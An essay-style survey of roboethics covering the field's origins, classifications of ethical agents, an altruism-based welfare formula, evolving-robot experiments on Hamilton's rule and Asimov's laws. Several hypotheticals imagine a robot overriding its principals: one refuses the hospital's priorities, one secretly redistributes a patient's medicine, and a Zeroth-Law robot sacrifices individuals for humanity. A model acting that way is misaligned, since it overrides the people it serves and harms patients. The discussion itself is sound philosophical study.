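# Roboethics: whether robots can be given ethical behaviour, and whether one ethics applies to robots and humans

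## What roboethics is and what it asks

Roboethics is the study of right and wrong in the making, use and behaviour of robots. It is a branch of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular fields of practice, and is most closely related to bioethics. Much of the field concerns people, including the engineers who decide when a robot is safe enough to sell, the hospitals and armies that buy it, and the workers who lose their jobs to it. Most of the philosophical difficulty comes from the narrower question of whether a robot can itself behave ethically and, if so, whether the same ethics applies to robots and humans.

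### Origins

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In *Roboetica*, Veruggio (2015) repeats his 2002 definition of it as an applied ethics that develops tools people of different groups and beliefs can share, so that robotics advances human society and nobody uses it against humankind. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) credits the theologian José María Galván and the roboticist Paolo Dario with the related idea of "technoethics", an account of the ethical side of technology that Galván presented in 2001 at a workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Japan.

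The word "roboethics" was first used publicly at a symposium in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. Scuola di Robotica's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), records two proposals made at the final round table. Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE, proposed a standing committee on roboethics, and Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop. The IEEE society set up its committee the same year. EURON paid for the workshop in 2005, and it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

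The organisers wanted robotics to face its ethical consequences early because of what had happened in other sciences. According to Veruggio, nuclear physics and genetic engineering faced theirs only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events". The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who observed the Sanremo debates, found that some researchers considered their work strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about near-term questions of good and bad conduct, such as whether a robot respects social conventions, and a third group worried about the gap between rich and poor countries.

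The Genoa workshop produced the field's first general overview, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). It draws on contributions from more than fifty scientists and scholars and sorts ethical problems by type of robot, from humanoids to surgical and military machines. Because it covers only about the next ten years, it sets aside consciousness, free will and robot rights as premature and focuses on "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users".

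The Roadmap nonetheless records four views of what a robot is, since roboticists and the public disagree about it:

- Robots are nothing but machines. They have no consciousness, no free will and no more autonomy than the designer put in, so roboethics is ordinary engineering ethics under a new name.
- Robots have an ethical dimension. This is Galván's view: technology is one of the things that set humans apart from animals, and a humanoid robot is a symbolic device with which people extend their own powers, including the power to do good.
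- Robots are moral agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that artificial agents can do good or evil, and can have good or evil done to them, whether or not they have minds.
- Robots are a new species. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on future technology, expects machines that exceed humans morally as well as intellectually.

The list runs roughly from the most modest view to the most extravagant, though Galván's view fits this order poorly because it is about people and what they do with their tools. The most modest view, that robots are mere machines, is also harder to defend than it looks. Elsewhere in the same document, Veruggio grants that a robot that learns from experience can behave in ways its designers cannot predict. Someone who holds this view can accept that, since weather is also unpredictable and nobody thinks it has a will, but they then need to define "no more autonomy than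 the designer put in" more carefully.

### One word, several ethics

The Roadmap leaves open whether roboethics is the ethics of robots or the ethics of the people who build them. In an interview (Veruggio and Operto, 2010, *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*), Veruggio said that it is a human ethics, not an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software. Other writers used "roboethics", or the similar term "robot ethics", for exactly what he ruled out. By 2015 he had settled for telling the meanings apart, and his slides distinguish "Roboethics", "Robot Ethics" and "Robot's Ethics". These labels are easy to confuse, although the ideas are distinct.

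Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes an office robot hurrying to deliver a parcel marked urgent. At the lift, it meets a person who leaves no room for it, or finds a wheelchair user already inside. May the robot ask them to give way? The same question arises in a hospital, where the parcel could be medicine that a patient upstairs needs soon.

Roboethics in Veruggio's strict sense concerns what the people around this robot ought to do. It covers whether the hospital should have bought the robot, what happens to the porter who used to carry the medicines, and who may look at the pictures its cameras take of patients in the corridor. It also covers whether anyone has tested the robot among people who walk slowly or cannot hear it coming. These questions would remain even if the robot never faced a hard choice. *Roboethics*, from the robotics institute IRI, lists design, research,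 implementation and use as the stages at which they arise. The five principles that an expert group of two British research councils drew up in 2010 are also addressed to the people who design, build and use robots.

The question at the lift door concerns the ethical code built into the robot. Somebody has to decide how much urgency justifies a request to the wheelchair user, whether the robot may repeat it, and what the robot does if the user refuses. Most writers now call this subject machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose behaviour follows ethical principles. Veruggio ties it to human ethics in two ways. Human ethics supplies the guidelines for acceptable behaviour, and the robot, which is unaware of the choices its makers have made, bears none of the responsibility. On this account, a robot that lets the wheelchair user go first has behaved acceptably, and any credit goes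 to its programmers.

An ethics of the robot's own would be different. Suppose the delivery robot had a conscience, understood what its errand meant, and was free to do otherwise. It might conclude that the hospital's list of priorities is unjust and refuse to follow it. One could then ask whether the robot deserved blame for the delay, and whether the hospital had any right to overrule it. Veruggio thinks it makes sense to talk about a robot's responsibilities or rights only if the robot is of this kind, which he calls hypothetical.

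In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2006) also lists three meanings, but they differ from Veruggio's: the ethics of people who design and use robots, the ethical systems built into robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The third, which covers a visitor who kicks the delivery robot, has no place of its own in Veruggio's scheme. Asaro thinks all three are aspects of one problem, how to distribute responsibility in a system of people and machines, and that anyone who studies only the robot or only the engineer will miss it. The lift example gives his view some support, because the robot's conduct there depends on a programmer's ranking of priorities, a pharmacist's decision to mark the dose urgent, and a manager's decision to have only one lift.

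Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, complains that discussions of "moral machines" blur the difference between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically. Veruggio had a similar worry about psychological words such as "knowledge", "intention" and "emotion". These words come from talk about humans, and people who apply them to machines may come to believe that the machine has what the human has. Veruggio and Operto report his remedy, a notation inspired by mathematics in which humans have "intelligence" and robots have "intelligence\*", with a star. The star keeps people from assuming that the two are the same because they share a name, but it doesn't show that they differ as much as he thinks.

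### Kinds of ethical agent

People who ask whether a robot "is ethical" may mean different things. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification that much of the later argument relies on. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for children to do it. The impact can be bad, and it can change even if the machine doesn't. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by their last two digits, does useful work until the end of 1999, and misleads its users from then on.

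Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must hand out the right amount of money, and devices that warn a pilot when the ground or another aircraft is too close. The hospital robot is an implicit ethical agent if it has a bumper that stops the motors whenever it touches a foot. The engineers designed the bumper with the idea that injuring people is wrong, but nothing in the bumper represents that idea.

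An explicit ethical agent represents ethical ideas. It can identify the ethically relevant facts of a situation, apply general principles to them, and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A delivery robot of this kind, when it reached the lift, would have one principle about urgent need and another about courtesy to disabled people, and would work out which took priority in that situation. In Moor's terms, an implicit agent acts according to ethics, whereas an explicit agent can act from ethics.

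Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor doubted that robots would join them in the foreseeable future, if ever. He advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, which he thought were a challenging enough goal to be interesting but still possible. His advice separates two questions that the phrase "robot's ethics" combines: whether a machine can reason from ethical principles, and whether it is conscious and free. A machine might reason well from ethical principles even if nobody has shown that it is conscious or free.

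Moor sorts machines into kinds, whereas Asaro places them on a continuum. It starts with machines whose decisions merely have moral significance for others. In his example, several patients are dying and only one dose of a life-saving medicine is left. Staff could roll dice, follow a principle or let a robot choose. The choice has moral weight in every case, even if the robot has no notion of it. The continuum then runs through robots with built-in ethical reasoning and robots that learn new ethical lessons, and ends with fully autonomous moral agents. Societies already treat children as being in the middle of this range, since adults neither treat a ten-year-old as a thing nor hold the child fully responsible.

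Both schemes rely on two terms from moral philosophy. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and deserve praise or blame for it. A moral patient is a being that others have duties to and can wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. A hurricane can kill people, but it is neither. Whether a robot can do wrong at the lift is therefore a separate question from whether the visitor who kicks it wrongs the robot itself, as opposed to the hospital that owns it.

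Two people can agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they define the term differently. Floridi's definition in the Roadmap counts a thing as a moral agent if it can perform actions for good or evil, and does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. The delivery robot may already meet that definition, but it is far from obvious that any robot meets the stricter one, which includes praise and blame.

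### Theories of right action, and a proposal

Philosophers offer three main families of ethical principles that a robot could reason from. One is consequence-based ethics, in which an action's results determine whether it is right. Under utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by what kind of action it is and by the will behind it. Its classic author, Immanuel Kant, held that a lie is wrong even when it would do some good.

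Virtue-based ethics starts from character and guides action by what an honest, kind or courageous person would do. People acquire such traits by practice, so the theory is more about how to become good than how to calculate the right act.

Roboticists have not treated the three theories alike. Veruggio's Roadmap mentions virtue ethics only to distinguish it from the "dominant" theories, among which it also counts contractualism, the view that morality consists of rules on which rational people would agree. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) reports that utilitarianism is particularly popular in the field because engineers can use it to quantify the benefit or harm a robot causes. This convenience would appeal to engineers whether or not the theory is true.

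How often the choice of ethical theory changes what a robot should do is partly an empirical question. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed lay people about what a robot should do when it helps an older adult sort pills and when it plays a game with a child. They also asked ethics experts to apply utilitarian, Kantian, care-based and virtue-based frameworks to both cases. When the person was performing badly, lay respondents were cautious about letting the robot deceive the older adult, for whom a mistake with pills is dangerous, and most of the frameworks also supported caution. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a robot before philosophers settle on a theory. But the stakes in this case are high, and rival theories may be especially likely to agree when that is so.

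One proposal is that a robot must know what to do and what not to do, judged by a single standard. An action is ethical when it is to the advantage of others, meaning that it brings everyone except the agent more gain in welfare than loss. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it could in principle cover both the delivery robot and the nurse waiting for the medicine. One objection is that only humans bear moral responsibility. Veruggio holds that robots are tools and that their makers answer for what the robots do. Another objection is that nobody should judge machines as moral agents. Asaro gives a cautious form of it, warning that people who grant robots this status too early may avoid responsibility for what they do through the robots. How far either objection applies depends on which part of ethical action is in question. Ethical action involves a standard, rules,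 a way of choosing, a judgement on what was done and someone who answers for it, and robots might share only some of these with humans.

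## Defining ethical action as advantage to others

The proposal that a robot acts ethically when it acts to the advantage of others goes back to an idea of Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who founded positivism. Comte coined the word "altruism" from *autrui*, "other people", and made living for others the centre of his ethics. The title page of his *Catéchisme positiviste* (1852) has the motto "Vivre pour autrui", live for others.

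Comte wanted to give altruism the authority of science. His *System of Positive Polity* (1851–1854) made ethics a science that would extend sociology to individuals, especially their feelings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*. He listed ten "affective forces" in the brain, seven egoistic and three altruistic, and thought the egoistic ones were naturally much stronger. For him, the great human problem was to make the altruistic forces stronger than the egoistic ones. He thought kind feelings were too unstable to do this alone and needed the help of the intellect. The intellect finds an order in nature that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, which gives the feelings something fixed to adjust to.

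Comte endorsed phrenology, and his map of the brain is outdated. He also argued from history. According to the historian Merz (1906), Comte believed he had observed altruistic feelings growing throughout history, and took this growth as a sign of what ought to be. Whether any fact can ground an ethics in this way is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as one weakness of Comte's system that it turns the question "What should I do?" into the engineering problem of how to make people more ethical. This may be a defect in a philosophy for humans, but it fairly describes the task of programming a robot to behave ethically.

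A program needs a test for individual actions, and a motto about how to live is too vague to provide one. The philosopher James Fieser gives such a test in his statement of ethical altruism. Whether an action is ethical depends on its consequences for everyone except the agent. The proposal for robots uses welfare to measure those consequences.

### Spencer's objection

Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher who also wanted a scientific ethics, argues in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that Comte's "live for others" fails as a universal rule just as "live for self" does, though less obviously. A creature has to live before it can act, so people who neglect themselves soon become unable to help others. One of his examples is a labourer who conscientiously keeps working in the sun, dies of sunstroke and leaves his family a burden to the parish. Another is a clerk who writes until his hand is useless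 and then sinks into poverty with his elderly parents.

An altruist can easily answer these cases by saying that the labourer should have rested for his family's sake. Comte himself condemned self-denial that makes a person less useful to others. Spencer's other arguments are harder to answer. He points out that sympathetic people enjoy seeing others happy, but if everyone's happiness consisted only in seeing others happy, nobody would have anything to enjoy. He also compares people to a cluster of warm bodies that heat one another. If each body stopped generating heat and relied on its neighbours, they would all go cold.

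Spencer also asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule at once. Each person would have to be unselfish enough to give away what he had worked for and selfish enough to accept what others had worked for. Spencer thinks no mind could combine the two. Even if people managed it, they would mostly pass the same benefits round in a circle and lose time doing so. He settles for a compromise in which people serve the general happiness mainly by pursuing their own to an adequate degree. According to the summary on New Advent, a Catholic reference site, Comte had ruled out such a compromise, holding that no just balance between egoism and altruism is possible and that one of them must prevail.

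Much of Spencer's objection doesn't apply to a robot that has no interests of its own. Parisi wrote in *Future Robots* (2014) that the robots of the time did not have motivations. Even a robot with a motivation, such as a drive to recharge, may have no welfare that can go up or down. A robot without welfare gives up nothing when it serves people, and it never has to accept anyone's sacrifice, so it doesn't have to be selfish and unselfish at once. In Spencer's comparison, it is like a pipe that carries heat between warm bodies but generates none. It does no harm as long as the people around it have happiness of their own. The rule would defeat itself only in a world containing only such robots, because nobody there could benefit.

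Spencer's point about survival carries over to robots in a weaker form. A delivery robot that never stops to charge will eventually run out of power while carrying somebody's medicine. But charging then benefits later patients, so the definition can allow for it as long as the robot plans beyond its current delivery.

Spencer also worries about the people who receive help. He claims that when generous people constantly give way to greedy ones, the greedy become greedier, until nobody can stand them. His only evidence is that all of us can remember social circles like this, but the claim doesn't depend on the giver being human. If a robot at a lift always gives way, people may get used to pushing in front of it, and may start doing the same to the porter.

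### The formula, and a case in a hospital corridor

The definition is easier to examine as a formula. Let $\Delta u_i(a)$ be the change in the welfare of individual $i$ if the agent does action $a$, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that individual's interests. The advantage of $a$ to others is then

$$A(a) = \sum_{i \neq \text{agent}} w_i \, \Delta u_i(a)$$

An action is to the advantage of others if the weighted sum of the gains and losses of everyone it affects, except the agent, is positive. An agent choosing between several such actions can pick the one with the largest sum.

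Utilitarianism uses the same kind of sum but counts the agent as well. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a format in which a machine could store several ethical theories and switch between them. They treat utilitarianism and egoism as the same calculation applied to different people. Egoism counts only the agent's satisfaction, utilitarianism counts everyone's, and ethical altruism counts everyone's except the agent's.

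A robot without welfare would always add zero to the sum of welfare, so judging its actions by advantage to others always gives the same result as utilitarianism. For a human, the results can differ considerably. Suppose a nurse can lift a fallen visitor at once or wait a few minutes for a hoist. Lifting would spare the visitor some discomfort, a gain of 2 units of welfare, but would injure the nurse's back, a loss of 5. Under utilitarianism she should wait, because lifting gives a total of −3. If only advantage to others counts, lifting gives +2, so she should lift the visitor despite the injury.

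This standard is therefore harmless for a robot but harsh for a nurse, to whom Spencer's complaint about ruinous self-sacrifice fully applies. Counting the agent's own advantage too would make the standard suit both of them and change nothing for the robot. But the standard would then be utilitarianism, and would lose its distinctive focus on advantage to *others*.

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine to a patient when a visitor falls in the corridor. If the robot continues, the patient gains 4 and the visitor loses 1. If it stops to help, the visitor gains 6, the patient loses 2, and the robot loses 1.

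| What the sum includes | Continue | Stop and help | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others only, equal weights | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Stop and help |
| Others and the robot, equal weights | 4 − 1 = 3 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 | Tie |
| Others only, patient's weight doubled | 8 − 1 = 7 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Continue |

With equal weights, both actions have a positive sum, so both are to the advantage of others. A robot that only checked whether an action was ethical in this sense could do either. To choose between them, it also has to compare the sums. Stopping has a sum of 4 and the other action has a sum of 3, so the robot should stop.

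The tie appears only if the robot's own loss counts, and it is unclear what a robot could lose. If it uses up its battery or scratches its arm, a later patient has to wait or the hospital pays for the repair. These are losses to others, so they count even under a definition that leaves the robot out, and the result is again a tie. Engineers therefore need to find out who suffers a loss before they ignore it as the robot's own.

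The weights matter more. If the visitor's weight is 1 and the patient's is $w$, continuing scores $4w - 1$ and stopping scores $6 - 2w$. The scores are equal when $w$ is 7/6. Above that, when the patient counts at least about 17 per cent more than the visitor, continuing scores higher and the robot should drive past a person lying on the floor, but nobody knows moral weights nearly that precisely.

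The definition requires weights but gives no method for setting them. Choosing them takes a moral argument. The patient might count for more because the hospital has taken on a duty of care, or the visitor might, being on the floor and perhaps without other help. Equal weights are also a moral choice, even if they look neutral. A robot could therefore predict perfectly what will happen to both people and still not know whom to help. The 4 and the 6 also depend on a judgement, because somebody had to measure a patient's relief and a visitor's relief on the same scale.

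### Altruism in evolving robots

Spencer also worried, on biological grounds, that egoists would come to predominate over altruists. People who sacrifice too much for others may die young, never marry, or lack the means to raise a family, and so leave fewer children like themselves. Biologists have since worked out under what conditions this is true.

In biology, altruism is behaviour that raises another individual's reproductive success, or fitness, and lowers one's own, whatever the motive. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) distinguishes it from cooperation, which raises the fitness of both the helper and the one who receives help. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a behaviour of this kind spreads when

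$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the altruist, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is their relatedness, a measure of how much more alike they are genetically than two random members of the population. A gene that makes its bearer help others reduces the number of copies that the bearer passes on. If the recipients tend to carry the same gene, however, they pass on extra copies, and these can more than make up the loss.

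The rule is hard to test on animals because researchers have to measure what the animals gain and lose in survival and offspring. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that there have been few tests. They studied a small bird whose adults sometimes help to care for the young of others, and found that helping lowered the helpers' chance of survival.

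With robots, researchers can set the costs and benefits themselves. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena half a metre square, with eight food items that the robots could push to a white wall. Each robot had six sensors and a tiny neural network, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item. A robot that kept the reward received $c$ points. If it shared, it received nothing, and the other seven robots split $b$ points equally.

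Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its points, and the genes mutated and sometimes recombined. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. In a group of eight clones, $r$ is 1. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, 42 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and a groupmate give two clones, so $r$ is 0.75. Other mixtures gave values of about 0.5 and 0.25, and groups of random robots gave 0. They combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

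The genes began with random values, and the robots at first shared about half of the food they collected. After 500 generations, they shared most of it wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and very little wherever $r$ was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When $r$ equalled $c/b$, sharing gave no net evolutionary advantage or disadvantage. The average level of sharing in these populations did not differ significantly from the initial half, and it varied far more from one population to the next, as expected from chance alone.

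This test was more demanding than it may seem, because simple derivations of the rule assume that each mutation has only a small effect and that genes act independently, and neither was true of these robots. In nearly 60 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the effect of a mutation depended on which other genes the robot had. But the experiment was designed so that costs and benefits added up, which they often don't in nature. The robots were also simulated, since breeding hundreds of generations of real machines is impossible, although the same laboratory had earlier transferred evolved controllers to real robots.

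Other simulations suggest the same. *Evolutionary Robotics Simulations Help Explain Why Reciprocity Is Rare in Nature* (2016) paired memoryless robots either with clones of themselves or with random partners.

In all ten runs with random partners, the robots became efficient foragers that hardly ever helped, whereas robots partnered with clones evolved to help often. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes an earlier foraging task in which related robots evolved to push large tokens together, even though this disadvantaged them individually, while unrelated robots pushed the small tokens that benefited them most.

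These results explain helping without appealing to kindness. Waibel and colleagues stress that their robots needed neither sophisticated cognition nor special genes for altruism. But explaining why robots help does not show that they ought to. Hamilton's rule is a weighted sum, like the ethical formula, but it gives the agent a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of $r$. Suppose that relatedness is 0.25 and that sharing loses a robot 3 points and gives the others 4. If points were welfare, sharing would be to the advantage of others by 4 points, and a utilitarian would also approve, because total welfare would rise by 1. Natural selection works against sharing, because 0.25 × 4 − 3 is −2, and in groups with this relatedness and this ratio of loss to gain the robots did evolve to keep their food.

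Nobody would conclude that keeping the food was right. A hospital robot that valued others by how closely they were related to it would give its patients no weight at all. An engineer could breed generous robots by filling each group with clones, but would need a reason other than relatedness for wanting them to be generous.

### Who counts, and who decides what is good for them

"Everyone except the agent" leaves open who is included in "everyone". *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) presents a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The robot follows a decision tree annotated with the reasons for each branch. It checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and whether it is small enough to be in danger, as a ladybird is and a cat is not. To recognise a ladybird, the robot would look for the colour and the dots and then check the whole image, since a piece of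 pizza can also be red with dots. If it recognises one, it stops and, if necessary, informs the owner.

Some owners, however, want a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders and flies, so the design makes an exception for these animals. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach, but says that not everyone has to share a machine's moral assumptions, because manufacturers can offer different devices and buyers can choose between them. He argues that a robot in the home or garden needs no global ethics and can simply do what its owner would do.

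Letting buyers decide whether a robot vacuum cleaner spares spiders makes commercial sense, but it makes a spider's moral standing depend on who bought the machine. Some of Bendel's reasons for sparing ladybirds are also about people, who like the insects and benefit when they eat aphids. Comte used a similar criterion. He included animals that had done important services for "Humanity", the object of his religion, and excluded humans he considered mere "producers of dung".

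A better reply is that the formula adds up changes in welfare, so it covers anything whose welfare can change. A ladybird or a spider counts if it can suffer, whether or not anybody likes it. Who counts is then a factual question, though a difficult one for insects. How much a beetle's life matters compared with a clean floor still depends on the weights in the formula.

Even when it is clear whose advantage counts, people can disagree about what that advantage is. Rautenbach and Keet discuss a case from an earlier paper by Millar. Mia, an alcoholic who can't look after herself because of an injury, has a care robot. When she is very drunk, she asks it for more alcohol. Bringing the drink has a positive value for her if her advantage is the satisfaction of her wishes, but a negative value if it is her health. The choice of weights can't settle this disagreement, because it is over whether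 the value is positive or negative.

A programmer who decides alone what counts as an advantage to others may repeat a mistake that John Stuart Mill found in Comte. Mill complained in 1865 that Comte found his own happiness in the affections and assumed that nobody could need anything else. Spencer adds that some goods cannot be given to someone else, such as a boy's pleasure in winning a game of marbles. If a patient is relearning to button his shirt, a care robot that does it for him may save him ten minutes but deprive him of the chance to do it himself, which is what he wanted.

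The best reply is to let people decide about their own welfare and to ask them while their judgement is sound. Mia could tell the robot, while sober, what to do when she is drunk. This works well for people who have planned ahead. It works less well if Mia, when sober, still says she wants the drink, or if she never gave instructions. Someone else then has to decide whether her wishes or her health come first.

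### Harm to one person, and the question of motives

Any rule that adds up gains and losses permits harm to one person if others gain enough. Rautenbach and Keet test their theories on a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is heading for five people and an automatic system can divert it onto a track where it will kill one worker. The system diverts the train if it follows a utilitarian theory, but not if it follows a Kantian one, because it would then be treating the worker as a mere means to saving the others. The definition by advantage to others also implies that the system should divert the train, since five lives outweigh one.

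Many people would accept this result for a train. They may be less comfortable with a hospital robot that divides one patient's prescribed medicine among five others who each need only a fifth of the dose, although the sum is the same. A defender of the definition can reply that patients will stop trusting the hospital once they learn that robots redistribute medicine, and that this loss could easily exceed the gain. This reply holds only if people find out, so it gives no reason against redistributing medicine in secret.

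One could also give extra weight to harm that the robot itself causes. If a death it causes counts more than five times as much as a life it saves, the robot will not sacrifice one patient for five, but it may still do so for a larger number. Only an infinite weight would rule out the sacrifice altogether, and then the robot could never drive down a corridor, because there is always a tiny chance that it will run someone over. It is more practical to forbid certain kinds of harm first and compare advantages only among the remaining actions. Most hospitals would probably want this, but advantage to others would then no longer be the only standard for what the robot does.

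The definition also ignores motives, as the train case shows. Rautenbach and Keet's system reasons on behalf of the railway company, and with an egoist theory it diverts the train too, because five deaths would bring the company worse publicity than one. By the definition, a company that saves five people to protect its reputation acts as ethically as one that cares about them, and so does a simulated robot that shares its food without any motive.

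The best reply comes from Mill's criticism of Comte. Mill wrote that Comte had required the test of conduct to be the only motive for it as well. Mill thought that the good of others could determine whether an act is right even when people act from other motives, including self-interest. If he is right, a robot can do the right thing without having any motive, and whether it deserves credit is a separate question. Motives still matter as evidence of what an agent will do next. A company that protects people for publicity may stop when no journalist is watching. Engineers can look for similar evidence about a robot in its program and test results.

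The definition needs a small change to exclude accidental benefits. Suppose a porter shoves a visitor out of spite and happens to push him clear of a falling shelf. The shove was to the visitor's advantage, so it counts as ethical under the original definition. It no longer counts if the definition uses the advantage the agent could reasonably expect instead of the advantage that resulted. The revised definition still does not distinguish a nurse who sits with a frightened patient because she cares about him from one who does it because her supervisor is in the room. The patient would probably mind which nurse he had, but this affects his advantage only if he learns her motive.

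## Giving a robot rules about what to do and what not to do

A delivery robot cannot add up everyone's gains and losses before each movement, and most hospitals would want it to rule out certain kinds of harm before doing any such calculation. Engineers therefore give robots rules. They can rank a few prohibitions, or list several duties and work out how to balance them. If the robot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write and respond to text, they can also write instructions in ordinary English.

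### Asimov's laws as a program

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov first stated his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a 1942 short story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except those that conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

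Because the laws have a fixed order, a programmer can turn them into a procedure. The robot needs a list of possible actions, some way of recognising humans, orders and harm, and a prediction of what each action will lead to, which the British roboticist Alan Winfield's robots get from a simulation. For each action $a$, the robot records three numbers:

$$v(a) = (v_1, v_2, v_3)$$

For each action, $v_1$ is 1 if the robot would harm a human or fail to prevent harm to one, $v_2$ is 1 if it would disobey an order, and $v_3$ is 1 if it would suffer damage. Otherwise, each is 0. The robot picks the action whose numbers come first in dictionary order, so it compares actions first by harm, then by obedience if they tie on harm, and by damage to itself only if they tie on both.

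Suppose a visitor is hitting a porter with a crutch and shouts at the delivery robot to stay back. The robot has an arm and can do three things.

| Action | Harm to a human | Disobedience | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive between the two men | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay back, as ordered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the attacker's arm, spraining his wrist | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Driving between the men ranks first because it is the only action that scores 0 for harm. The robot disobeys the attacker and takes the blows on its casing, which is what most people would want.

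Suppose a bed blocks the way, so the robot can't get between the attacker and the porter he is beating. It can only sprain the attacker's wrist or stand by. Both actions involve harm to somebody, so they rank equally on harm and the robot chooses by obedience. It stays back because the attacker told it to. Asimov's wording avoids this absurd result, because an order that lets a person come to harm isn't binding. But his wording then gives no answer, because it forbids both actions.

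The obvious fix is to measure how much harm each action involves. If the sprain counts as 1 and the porter's injuries as 8, the robot should hold the attacker's arm. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, discuss a similar case, in which a robot refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being. They used a language model to look for such problems and amend the First Law. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

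Under this repair, the robot compares harm first and considers orders only when two actions involve exactly the same amount of harm. That almost never happens, because almost everything a robot does changes somebody's risk by a tiny amount. A robot asked to fetch a newspaper would stay parked, because it is slightly more likely to trip somebody if it moves. A programmer can tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, but the laws don't specify the threshold.

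Asimov's laws don't define harm either. If harm includes distress, a robot must stop a doctor from telling a patient that he has cancer, because the First Law also forbids letting a person come to harm by doing nothing. If harm means only bodily injury, the First Law doesn't stop a robot from helping somebody empty the porter's bank account.

### Conflicting orders and distant consequences

The Second Law doesn't rank the people who give orders. If one patient tells the robot to open the window and another tells it to close it, the law requires it to obey both, and a child's order has the same force as a surgeon's. Asimov showed a worse problem in his 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he can't defend himself without harming them. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Anderson retell this story in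 *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, to argue that Asimov himself showed the laws to be unsuitable.

In "Runaround", Asimov's most famous example of a robot under the Three Laws, a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch a critical supply from a pool on Mercury, but senses danger there and ends up running in circles around the pool. Speedy is weighing the law of obedience against the law of self-protection. The order was given casually, which makes it weak, and the makers gave this expensive robot an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so the two balance at a certain distance from the pool. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight in, because obedience comes before self-protection. Instead, it stays stuck without the supply until a human deliberately walks into danger.

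The clause about inaction has no limit in space or time. People come to harm all over the city while the robot delivers its medicine, so if it followed the clause literally, it would abandon its round to prevent accidents at the nearest dangerous road junction. Engineers could limit the clause to harm that the robot can see, but then it would not have to help someone behind a closed door.

Asimov later placed a "Zeroth Law" above the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. The robot may therefore injure one person to protect everyone else, which helps if the attacker in the corridor is about to release a deadly virus. But the robot now has to predict consequences for billions of people. As with any sum of advantages, it may also sacrifice one person when it calculates that humanity gains enough. Sermanet and colleagues raise both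 worries about a modern rule that a machine should do what is best for humanity. Nobody can foresee all the long-term effects of an action, and a machine following the rule may do unnecessary damage to individuals. A robot that makes a bad forecast is more dangerous under the Zeroth Law than without it, because the law can override the ban on injuring people.

### Duties that a robot has to balance

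The Andersons gave up fixed rankings in favour of the British philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless it conflicts with a more important duty. For example, people should keep their promises, but should break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Which duty is more important depends on the case, so the Andersons wanted a principle for deciding this in each situation the robot will meet.

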